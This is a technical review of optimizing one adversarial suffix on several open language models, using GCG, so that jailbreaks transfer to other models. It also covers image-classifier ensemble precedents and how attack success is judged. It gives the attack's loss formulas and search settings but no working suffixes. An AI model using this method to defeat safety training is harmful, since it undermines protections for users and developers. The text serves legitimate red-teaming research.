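# Optimizing one adversarial suffix on several language models to make it transfer

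## What suffixes, source models and transfer are

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually nonsense to humans, that an attacker finds by optimization and appends to a harmful request so that a safety-trained language model answers instead of refusing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method for finding one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG starts from a filler string and swaps one piece at a time, using the model's gradients to choose which swaps to try.

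Computing gradients requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which the companies behind the large commercial chatbots keep private. An attacker can still search for a suffix on models whose weights anyone can download and then try it on other models, which sometimes works. Optimizing one suffix on several open models at once is meant to make this work more often, since a suffix that succeeds on several models should depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

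### Tokens, refusals and access

Before a language model processes text, a *tokenizer* cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. Different developers build different tokenizers, so one might cut "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and another into "unhelp" and "ful".

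The tokenizer restricts the search for a suffix much more than its use. For each position in the suffix, GCG's gradient has one number per vocabulary entry. The optimizer can add the gradients of two models that share a tokenizer because their entries line up. If the tokenizers differ, the same entry stands for different pieces of text in each model, and the sum is meaningless. A finished suffix is plain text, so any model that receives it can split it into tokens with its own tokenizer.

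Developers use safety training to make a model decline harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks against many models, describes the usual result as a "refusal mechanism", in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. After a harmful request, the opening words of an apology become the most likely continuation. GCG leaves the request as the user wrote it and searches for tokens that make an affirmative opening more likely, in the expectation that a model that has begun by agreeing will carry on.

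Refusal also shows up in the model's internal activations. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) uses the *refusal direction*, which is the average of the activations over a set of harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the activations strongly in the opposite direction were more likely to work on requests other than the one they were optimized on.

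Someone with *white-box* access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while someone with *black-box* access can only send text and read what comes back. A company that hosts a model may also filter its inputs and outputs and add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, so a suffix that fails on a hosted service may have been stopped by a filter. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) kept their discussion of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* short because they could not see the filters and OpenAI might have patched the models against known suffixes without announcing it.

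### Universality and transfer

A *source model* is an open model used to optimize the suffix. A *target model* is a model that was not used in the optimization and on which the finished suffix is tested. *Transfer* is success on a target model. A *universal* suffix is one that works on many different requests.

The literature sometimes uses "transfer" for universality as well. Ball and colleagues use "intra-model transfer" when a suffix found for one request works on other requests to the same model, and "inter-model transfer" when it works on another model. In this report, transfer means only inter-model transfer.

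A suffix can be universal without transferring to other models. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters, using 25 harmful requests. It then worked on 84 of 100 unseen requests. That makes it universal by any reasonable standard, but the result doesn't show whether it works on any other model. When Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment with three suffixes, the best one worked on about 60% of unseen requests and the average was 38%, so universality varied a good deal from run to run even on one model. In their separate transfer tests, suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat did not work on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the next size up in the same release, or the other way round, although models this closely related are about the easiest targets one could choose. The universality and transfer tests used different suffixes and different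 rules for counting a success, so together they are not a single controlled demonstration.

Transfer between two models can be stronger in one direction than in the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2, which resisted attacks comparatively well, worked better on the more easily attacked Qwen 2.5 than suffixes optimized on Qwen did on Llama.

### Two meanings of "ensemble"

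Papers in this field use the word *ensemble* for two procedures that have little to do with each other.

The first takes place during the search, when the optimizer adds up the losses of several source models and looks for a single suffix that makes the total low. This group of models is a *source ensemble*. Meade and colleagues use "ensemble" in this sense, but loosely enough to include a single model.

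The second procedure takes place after the search. The attacker tries several finished suffixes one after another on the same request and counts a success if any of them works. This is an *attempt ensemble*. In the results row that Zou and colleagues label "Ensemble", they tried three short suffixes and a fourth made by joining them. Those suffixes came from source ensembles, so the row involves both procedures.

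If the model gives the same answer every time, an attempt ensemble does at least as well as its best member, because the best member is one of the attempts. Suppose two suffixes each work on 30 requests out of 100. Trying both succeeds on 30 requests if the suffixes work on the same ones and on 60 if they have none in common, even though neither suffix has improved.

When the model's answers involve chance, repeated tries alone raise the number of successes. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A request with a 1% chance per try thus succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, with no suffix or other trick, and sampled 50 answers to each with the randomness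 turned up. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. That figure overstates the danger because, as they point out, many of the requests are not very harmful. It still shows how much a "success if any attempt works" rule can contribute without a suffix, so a gain from an attempt ensemble is no evidence that a source ensemble produced a better suffix.

### Families, distillation and two kinds of safety training

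Whether a target is independent of the source models depends on where they came from. Developers further train a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to make one or more chat models. A *model family* is a set of models that share a base model, and so usually a tokenizer and much of their weights. Papers also use the term for different sizes in one release, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which share a tokenizer and a training recipe but not weights.

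*Distillation* is training one model on another model's answers. It can make two models similar in ways that can't be seen from their weights or tokenizers. Vicuna, an open chat model that many suffix experiments use as a source, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggest this may be why suffixes from Vicuna worked better on OpenAI's models than on others. If they are right, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are more alike than one would expect of models from different developers.

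Meade and colleagues divided safety training into two broad kinds, a division that later work has tended to follow. *Preference-optimized* alignment uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the chat model is trained to score well on its predictions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of comparisons without the second model. *Fine-tuned* alignment uses only example answers, some of them refusals, which the model learns to imitate. This includes distillation from a model that already refuses. Of the 13 ready-made open models that Meade and colleagues tested, only the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models had gone through RLHF or DPO.

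Fine-tuned and preference-optimized models can refuse unsafe requests at similar rates when no suffix is added. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B base model partly on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of unsafe requests, their model answered harmfully 0.2% of the time on average, against 1.0% for one of the preference-optimized Starling models. But suffixes transferred much less readily to preference-optimized models in their tests, so a model's ability to refuse plain requests did not show how well it would resist suffixes.

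### Attack success rate and who decides it

The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which it gets a harmful answer. Some models answer some harmful requests even without a suffix, so Meade and colleagues report *ΔASR*, the ASR with the suffix minus the ASR without it, and set negative values to zero.

In an invented example, an experimenter sends a model 100 harmful requests and it answers 12 of them harmfully. When she appends a suffix to each request, it answers 30 harmfully, so the ASR is 30% and the ΔASR is 18 points. If it had answered only 9 harmfully with the suffix, the ΔASR would be 0, not −3. A useless suffix can therefore score slightly above zero by chance but never below it, which biases small positive averages slightly upward.

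All of this requires a *judge*, the rule, classifier or person that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If the answer contains none of them, the attack counts as successful. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses such a rule as its main measure, with 30 phrases and a minimum length of ten characters, and a language-model judge as a check. The rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. However, it detects the absence of a familiar refusal, which Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls only a weak proxy for compliance.

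Suffixes expose this weakness especially well. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that garbled text in the prompt, of the kind GCG produces, can lead a model to write incoherent, harmless answers. In the invented case, 55 of the 70 answers with the suffix that were not harmful might be ordinary refusals, and the other 15 might be word salad or questions about what the user meant. A careful reader would count 30 successes, but the phrase list would count 45 because it would include those 15 answers.

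| Invented example, 100 requests | Careful judge | Refusal-phrase judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without the suffix | 12 | 12 |
| Harmful answers with the suffix | 30 | 45 |
| ΔASR | 18 points | 33 points |

Chouldechova and colleagues write the general relation as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the example α is 0.30, the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 15 out of 70, which gives 0.45. Subtracting the baseline does not remove the error, because the nonsense answers appear only when the suffix is there. If the judge made the same proportion of mistakes on the plain requests, the baseline would rise to about 31 and the ΔASR would come out at about 14, below the true 18. ΔASR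 is inflated when the suffix itself provokes the judge's mistakes, and a string of nonsense is a good candidate for doing that.

Phrase lists can also make the opposite error, counting an answer as a refusal when it apologizes and then complies. The ASR they give also depends on how much of the answer the experimenter lets the model write. Mazeika and colleagues found that this choice alone could change the ASR by up to 30%.

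Trained classifiers and language-model judges are better, though how much better depends on the answers they label. Mu compared six of them with human labels on 400 answers, some of them from GCG attacks, and the best three were 88% to 92% accurate. On a second, harder set with no outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge, a language model that follows a fixed written instruction, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it labeled as successes were failures according to the human labels. Ball and colleagues gave the same instruction to a different language model and measured 98.65% agreement with people on their own data. Both figures may be correct, because accuracy depends on both the judge and the answers, so a paper that reuses a judge can't assume it will be as accurate on new data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026)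 compared WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusals, with human readers and found that it marked many refusals as compliance but few compliant answers as refusals.

Measurements of transfer can mislead when the judge's mistakes differ from target to target. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which exactly half of the attacks succeed on each of two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each. They also cite a real case in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for harm, which rarely happened with other models.

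## 2016–2022: Attacking several image classifiers at once

Optimizing against several models at once comes from research on image classifiers, neural networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. An *adversarial image* is a picture whose pixels an attacker has altered slightly, so that people still see the same object but the classifier mislabels it. The attacker follows a model's gradients to find the alteration, much as GCG does to find a suffix. Pixels are easier to work with than tokens because the attacker can raise or lower a pixel's value slightly, whereas GCG can only swap one token for another.

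### What a single source model could do

By 2016 several groups had shown that adversarial images made on one classifier often fooled others, mostly on small datasets such as handwritten digits. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved the question to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. They separated two aims. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it gives one particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. (This has nothing to do with the term *target model*.)

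They used five classifiers: three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They tested on 100 photographs that all five labeled correctly, and for each one they picked a label very different from the correct one, such as "sea lion" for a pug.

Untargeted adversarial images transferred well. When Liu and colleagues made them on one classifier, the other four labeled only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Every classifier stayed at least 66% accurate on images with random noise about as large as the adversarial changes, so degraded image quality alone doesn't explain the errors.

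Targeted images hardly transferred. Their own source model gave them the chosen label every time, but the other models did so only 0% to 4% of the time. Allowing larger changes to the pixels raised the upper end only to 5%. This is less surprising given that any of 999 wrong labels satisfies an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack needs one particular label. Liu and colleagues also mapped the labels that each classifier gave across a flat slice through the space of possible images, centered on the original photograph. No classifier gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole slice, so a search confined to a few directions will usually not reach the target label.

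### The ensemble objective

Liu and colleagues guessed that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another one. For a targeted attack they proposed to find the altered image x* that minimizes

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ) + λ × d(x, x*)

Here pᵢ is the probability that source model i gives to the chosen label when it sees x*, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The first term is small when the weighted average of these probabilities is close to 1. The second term penalizes the distance d between the altered image and the original x, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. In the experiments, they weighted the models equally, set λ to zero, and controlled the size of the change through the optimizer's step size instead.

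To test the idea, they held out each of the five classifiers in turn, made adversarial images using the other four, and tried them on the one left out. For each held-out classifier, the table compares the result with the best result from images made using a single classifier.

| Held-out classifier | Targeted, best single source | Targeted, four sources | Untargeted, best single source | Untargeted, four sources |
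|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% | 95% |

The comparison somewhat favors the single sources, since an attacker would not know in advance which one was best. Larger distortions do not explain the gain, because the pixel changes are about equally large in the targeted columns and smaller for the four-source images in the untargeted columns. With 100 photographs, each figure could easily be off by several points, but an error of that size would not account for a rise from 2% to 46%.

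The gain was very uneven, though. GoogLeNet was the hardest classifier to fool into giving a chosen label, and in untargeted attacks on it, four sources did no better than VGG-16 alone, although they needed a smaller change to the image. One possible reason is that the sources for each held-out ResNet included two other ResNets, while those for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet included no classifier from the same family. Liu and colleagues' single-source results don't clearly support this, since images made on one ResNet did not necessarily fool another ResNet better than images made on VGG-16 did. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of their similarity to the target.

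They also tried the images on Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling service whose models, training data and list of labels they did not know. Judging by eye, they found that 18% of the targeted images made on four sources received a label close to the chosen one, against 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. The four-source images were also more heavily distorted than the VGG-16 ones. This probably matters little for the targeted figures, given their results with more distortion on ImageNet, but it may explain some of the smaller relative gap in how often Clarifai gave a label unrelated to the true one (76% against 57%).

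When Liu and colleagues took a single step along the gradient instead of optimizing over many steps, targeted adversarial images made on several classifiers transferred no better than images made on one.

### Probabilities, logits or losses

Several models can be combined at different points in the calculation. Liu and colleagues' formula averages the models' probabilities. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compared this with averaging the *logits*, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, and with averaging the *losses*, which means taking the logarithm of each model's probability before averaging.

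For example, suppose that in a targeted attack on two models, one gives the chosen label a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.45, for a loss of 0.80. Averaging the two separate losses gives 3.51, because the second model's loss alone is 6.9. When the probabilities are averaged, the gradient weights each model by its share of the total probability, which is only about 0.1% for the second model, so the optimizer does little to raise that model's probability. Averaging the losses gives both models equal weight.

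Liu and colleagues found that their images drew the chosen label from the models they were made on at rates of only 63% to 99%, and suggested this was because the objective does not require any individual model to be fooled. However, their procedure computes a separate update for each of the four models and adds them, which seems closer to adding losses than their formula implies.

In untargeted attacks, by contrast, averaging probabilities puts most of the weight on the models that still classify the image correctly, because the optimizer is trying to lower the probability of the true label. Dong and colleagues compared this case in detail, using four ordinary classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs and holding out one classifier at a time. Their optimizer also used *momentum*. Each step follows a running sum of past gradients, so a single odd gradient has less effect on its direction.

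| Held-out classifier | Best single source | Three sources, losses | Three sources, probabilities | Three sources, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 62.1% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

Logits did best every time, including with the two other optimizers tested. But any way of combining three sources beat the best single source by at least ten points, while choosing logits over losses added four to nine. Momentum added 16 to 26 points, about as much as the two extra sources did. Without it, the figures in the logit column would be 72.1%, 61.0%, 54.4% and 43.5%.

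The ranking of the three methods did not hold in every study. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, found that averaging losses worked at least as well as averaging logits. They ran targeted attacks with 20 source models on 100 images and one target classifier, so their result and the earlier ranking may both be right for their own settings. They also point out that averaging losses is the most general method, because it uses only one number from each model and so works for tasks where the outputs are not lists of probabilities. The attacks on language models also add the losses from each model.

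Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition with logit averaging and momentum, a method that *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also describes. Their targeted attacks transferred poorly. With six source models and a perturbation three times as large as in the untargeted tests, these attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images for the source models but on only 11% to 18% for an ordinary held-out classifier. The rate was below 1% for held-out classifiers with *adversarial training*, whose developers had added adversarial images to the training data. Untargeted attacks on the same defended classifiers succeeded 23% to 40% of the time, but the source models for those attacks included the other defended classifiers.

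### Why adding models might help

Dong and colleagues explained the gain as less overfitting. They compared making an adversarial image to training a model, with the source models as the training data and an unseen target as the test set. An optimizer that works on one classifier for long enough will exploit quirks that no other classifier has. One gradient step on Inception v3 fooled it 72% of the time and Inception v4 28% of the time. Ten steps fooled Inception v3 every time but Inception v4 only 23% of the time. Liu and colleagues found an example of such a quirk in VGG-16. In their slice through image space, it had a small hole inside the region where it gave the correct label. None of the other classifiers had a hole there, so an image that lands in it fools only VGG-16.

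Training data helps only to the extent that it resembles the test set. The failures on defended classifiers suggest that source models likewise help only to the extent that they resemble the target, so adding more of them doesn't always improve transfer.

Other explanations concern what the models have in common. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, summarizes an early explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, which holds that neural networks behave almost linearly around a given image, so what matters is the direction of the change, and that models trained for the same task learn similar functions and share the vulnerable directions. Liu and colleagues found this too simple for ImageNet, since the gradients of their five classifiers were almost perpendicular to one another. However, the boundaries of the regions where the classifiers gave the correct label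 lined up well.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular changes to the same image would each fool a classifier. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, the average was about 44, and about 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are more common for images, the numbers were 15 and 2. Their method uses the fact that at most 1/α² perpendicular unit steps can each overlap with the gradient by at least α, so 44 such steps can each overlap with it by about 0.15. A step can therefore point far from a model's own gradient and still fool the model, if it is long enough.

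They also measured how far apart the models' boundaries were. In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary lay 1.64 units from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was about 0.32 away from the first. Their attacks moved the image by 5 units, past both boundaries.

### A linear example

Three made-up models show what this implies for ensembles. Each model multiplies the three numbers of its input by the matching numbers of its own direction and adds the results to get a score. The two source models have directions A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the target model has direction C = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The attacker can change the input by a step of length 1 and wants to raise the score as much as possible.

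Attacking A alone means stepping along (1, 0, 0), which raises C's score by 0.80. Attacking A and B together means stepping along their sum, (1.6, 0.8, 0). This has length 1.79, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.894, 0.447, 0), and C's score rises by 0.8 × 0.894 + 0.6 × 0.447 = 0.98. If the target's direction is (0, 0, 1) instead, neither step changes its score. The table adds a step along B alone and one more target.

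| Target's direction | Step along A | Step along B | Step along A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An ensemble helps only when the target shares the direction that the sources have in common. The target in the first row does, but attacking B alone would have worked nearly as well, so most of the improvement over A comes from adding a better source. In the second row, adding B nearly halves the effect of attacking A alone. In the third, no combination of A and B has any effect, and more sources would not help unless one of them had a third component. Real images have many thousands of dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the third row is the normal result for a target that has nothing in common with the sources.

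Tramèr and colleagues built a real case of this kind. They took pictures of the digits 3 and 7 and set two central pixels so that their signs matched in every 7 and differed in every 3. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, but a quadratic one can, and learned to rely on it. Before the change, adversarial images had transferred between the two at a rate above 60%. Afterwards both classifiers were still easy to fool, but adversarial images made for one didn't work on the other. Fooling both required adding together the alterations that fooled each one separately. Fooling both would not be evidence that the same image could fool a third model that relied on something else.

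### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed the directions shared by models built by different people to the training data. They call any function that turns an image into a number a *feature*. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and *non-robust* if a small, deliberate change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust. Two models trained on similar data will therefore probably learn similar non-robust features, and a change that flips such a feature will fool both.

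In their main experiment, they altered each training picture slightly so that a standard classifier would give it a different label, then changed its label to match. To a person, the dataset looks mislabeled throughout. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, a new classifier trained only on this dataset still got 63.3% of ordinary test pictures right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Apart from a small leak of ordinary features, which another researcher measured, it could only have learned this from patterns that people don't notice.

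Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. The theory predicts this, though it is a correlation across five designs. The theory doesn't cover every adversarial image. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that don't exploit fragile features and don't transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) accepts that fragile features matter but argues that they rest on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones, and so are less strange than they look.

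Results from other attacks fit the idea that a source must have learned something the target has learned too. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (2020), Tashiro, Song and Ermon used source models to suggest directions, which their attack then tested on the target. Using several sources made the attack stronger, but directions suggested by networks with random weights had no useful effect. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) reports that an attack trained on four ImageNet classifiers worked better than one trained on a single classifier, even against classifiers trained on other datasets. The results still varied widely with the target. After the four-source attack, a classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, got 22% of pictures right, while a classifier for photographs of house numbers got 86% right.

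### Searching over the weights

All of these ensembles gave their sources fixed weights, usually equal ones. In the linear example, weighting A and B in the ratio 7 to 15 would do better, because the step would then point exactly along C and raise the target's score by the full 1.00. The attacker can't work out this ratio without knowing C, but can try different weights and see how the target responds.

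Cai and colleagues used 20 source models and adjusted the weight of each during the attack. Their method starts with equal weights, makes an altered image and sends it to the model under attack. If the attack fails, the method makes two new images, one with a source's weight raised slightly and one with it lowered, and keeps whichever brings the model closer to the chosen label. Then it moves on to the next source. The search is short because it adjusts only 20 numbers, while a search over the pixels would adjust many thousands.

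In targeted attacks on 1,000 images, the attack succeeded on 95.9% for VGG-19, 99.4% for DenseNet-121 and 99.7% for ResNeXt-50, using an average of 3.0, 1.8 and 1.8 queries. Rival methods needed about 70 to 270 queries on average and succeeded less often. The success rate on all three classifiers rose as the number of source models increased from 4 to 10 to 20, but the time per image also rose, from 2.4 to 18 seconds. Later image attacks would use dozens of models and extend to chatbots that accept pictures.

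These figures do not measure transfer in the sense used here, because the weights are chosen using feedback from the model under attack. The first query comes closest to a transfer test, since it uses equal weights and no feedback. It succeeded on 54% of images for VGG-19 and 75.5% for DenseNet-121. Even these rates come from favorable cases, because each classifier under attack had at least one close relative among the 20 sources, which included VGG-13 and VGG-16, two other DenseNets and a larger ResNeXt.

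Cai and colleagues also ran a test without feedback from the target. They searched once against VGG-19, saved the altered image from each round, and tried the saved images in turn on six other classifiers. This method combines an attempt ensemble with a source ensemble, so some of its success comes from the number of tries. The attack succeeded almost every time on five of the six classifiers. On the sixth, ViT-L-16, a vision transformer whose design differs from most of the sources, the success rate rose from 18% at the start to 63% after the whole series.

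They name the need for a diverse set of source models as a limitation of the method. They could easily meet this need because the software library they used offered 56 classifiers trained on ImageNet, but they expected it to matter for tasks with fewer available models.

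## 2023: One suffix optimized on several language models

Before 2023, automatic searches had rarely made a safety-trained language model answer a harmful request, even when the attacker had the model's weights. Zou and colleagues changed this mostly by combining other people's published ideas. They optimized the suffix to make the model begin its response affirmatively, improved an existing token search method, and summed the losses from many requests and several models, much as the image attacks had done.

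### The loss for one request and one model

The optimizer needs a number that falls as the model gets closer to complying. Zou and colleagues use the probability of an affirmative opening that repeats the request. If the request were for a lemon cake recipe, the opening would be "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake". Let x be everything the model reads, including the request and the suffix, and let y₁ to y_H be the tokens of the opening. The loss is

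L(x) = −log [ p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1}) ]

Each factor is the probability of one token of the opening, given x and the opening's earlier tokens. The loss is 0 if the opening has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Suppose the opening has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.00072 and the loss is 7.2. If a better suffix raises the first probability to 0.5, the product becomes 0.36 and the loss falls to 1.0. The first token matters most in this example because the other tokens are already likely once the model has written "Sure".

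Zou and colleagues decided against optimizing for a complete harmful answer because a request usually has many suitable answers, and the model may be more likely to produce others than the one the attacker wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request, so it is no use for optimizing a universal suffix. The word "Sure" alone is too unspecific a target. A suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" more likely without producing anything harmful. Repeating the request in the opening of the answer keeps the model on the subject.

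A low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because a model may write the affirmative opening and then refuse anyway (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026, *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*).

### How GCG chooses a swap

Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes in their single-model experiments. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, there are 640,000 possible single-token swaps at every step, and finding the best one by trying them all would require running the model on each. GCG uses gradients to narrow down the swaps, then computes the exact loss for the few that remain.

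To get a gradient, GCG represents each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if each entry rose slightly. For every position in the suffix, GCG shortlists the tokens with the most negative gradients, since these seem most likely to lower the loss. It then draws a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In the same experiments, the shortlists held 256 tokens per position, or 5,120 in total, and GCG measured the loss for 512 swaps, less than 0.1% of all possible single-token swaps.

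The algorithm keeps the best suffix in the batch even if it is worse than the one it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. For their transfer tests, Zou and colleagues therefore kept the suffix with the lowest loss from the whole run.

Most of GCG's design comes from earlier work. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked text classifiers by changing single characters. It used the same kind of gradient to estimate the best change from one forward and one backward pass, and relied on that estimate without measuring the loss of each alternative. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searched for prompts that reveal what a language model knows, not for attacks. It used the gradient only to shortlist replacements for one position, then measured the exact loss of each. GCG shortlists replacements for all positions and uses the exact losses to choose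 which position to change.

Zou and colleagues found that this last difference mattered a great deal. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt at the same number of exact measurements per step, and with GBDA and PEZ, two methods that search in a continuous space instead of swapping tokens directly. The table shows how often each method made a model write an exact harmful string, and how often one suffix optimized on 25 requests worked on 100 unseen requests to the same model.

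| Method | Exact string, Vicuna-7B | Exact string, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Unseen requests, Vicuna-7B | Unseen requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

The exact-string results are stronger evidence than the results on unseen requests, which rest on one suffix per method and model, because each method ran a separate search for each of 100 strings. Some of GCG's lead over AutoPrompt on Llama-2-7B-Chat may be luck, since GCG averaged 38% in Meade and colleagues' three repeat runs, close to AutoPrompt's 35%. However, Meade and colleagues used a different judge.

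The gradient is only a rough guide even in GCG. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,000 steps of GCG and found that the winning swap usually replaced a token with a positive gradient, meaning that the gradient estimate already counted that token as harmful to the attack. GCG picks positions at random, so many of the swaps it tests are at positions that are unlikely to help. Li and colleagues limited the swaps to the promising positions and changed several tokens at once. Their version ran up to 1.5 times as fast as GCG and succeeded on 74% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 54% for GCG.

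### Tokens instead of pixels

The gradient is accurate for the tiny steps of an image attack, but replacing a token is a large change. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if the model read a blend of mostly the old token and a little of the new one, which a text prompt can't contain. A swap that lowers the loss for a 1% blend may not lower it for a full replacement, so GCG has to measure the actual losses of candidate swaps.

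An attacker who has the weights can avoid the problem by optimizing the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. Embeddings can change by any amount, and Zou and colleagues found such attacks relatively trivial to construct. But the optimized embeddings usually match no real tokens, so they can't be entered into a public chatbot, which accepts only text. PEZ tries to solve this by repeatedly moving the embeddings to the nearest real tokens, but it failed almost completely in the comparison above.

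Even a sequence of real tokens may be impossible to type. Suppose the optimizer places the token "book" before the token "shelf", and the tokenizer has a single token for "bookshelf". When the attacker sends the text, the tokenizer produces the single token, and the model receives input the optimizer never tested. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks, checks for such merges, including those where the suffix meets the request or the surrounding chat format. Earlier programs missed these because they checked only the suffix by itself.

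GCG's loss has no counterpart to the distance penalty in the image loss, so in one respect the attacker on a language model has more freedom. Changes to an image must be small because the attack is pointless if people also see a different object. Attacks on text classifiers face a similar limit, since changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only word swaps likely to preserve the meaning, they fooled a sentiment classifier on just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A harmful request has no correct label to preserve. Zou and colleagues argue that no added text should make a harmful answer acceptable, so the attacker may add any text.

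The drawback is that a person or a program can easily notice the suffix. One defense is to block prompts to which a language model assigns a very low probability. With a filter strict enough to block 5% of real users' prompts, Nurlanov and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on only 14% of requests to Llama 2.

The attacks also differ in what counts as success. A targeted image attack succeeds when the classifier gives the chosen label, whereas the affirmative opening is only a proxy for a harmful answer. However, chat models begin many harmless answers with "Sure, here is", while the labels that Liu and colleagues chose were unrelated to the pictures. This difference may partly explain why suffixes transferred between some language models when targeted images made on a single classifier almost never did, but nobody has tested this by changing only the target.

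### Many requests and several models

To make one suffix work on many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses. If xⱼ is the jth request and s is the suffix, the total for several source models is

L_total(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(xⱼ + s)

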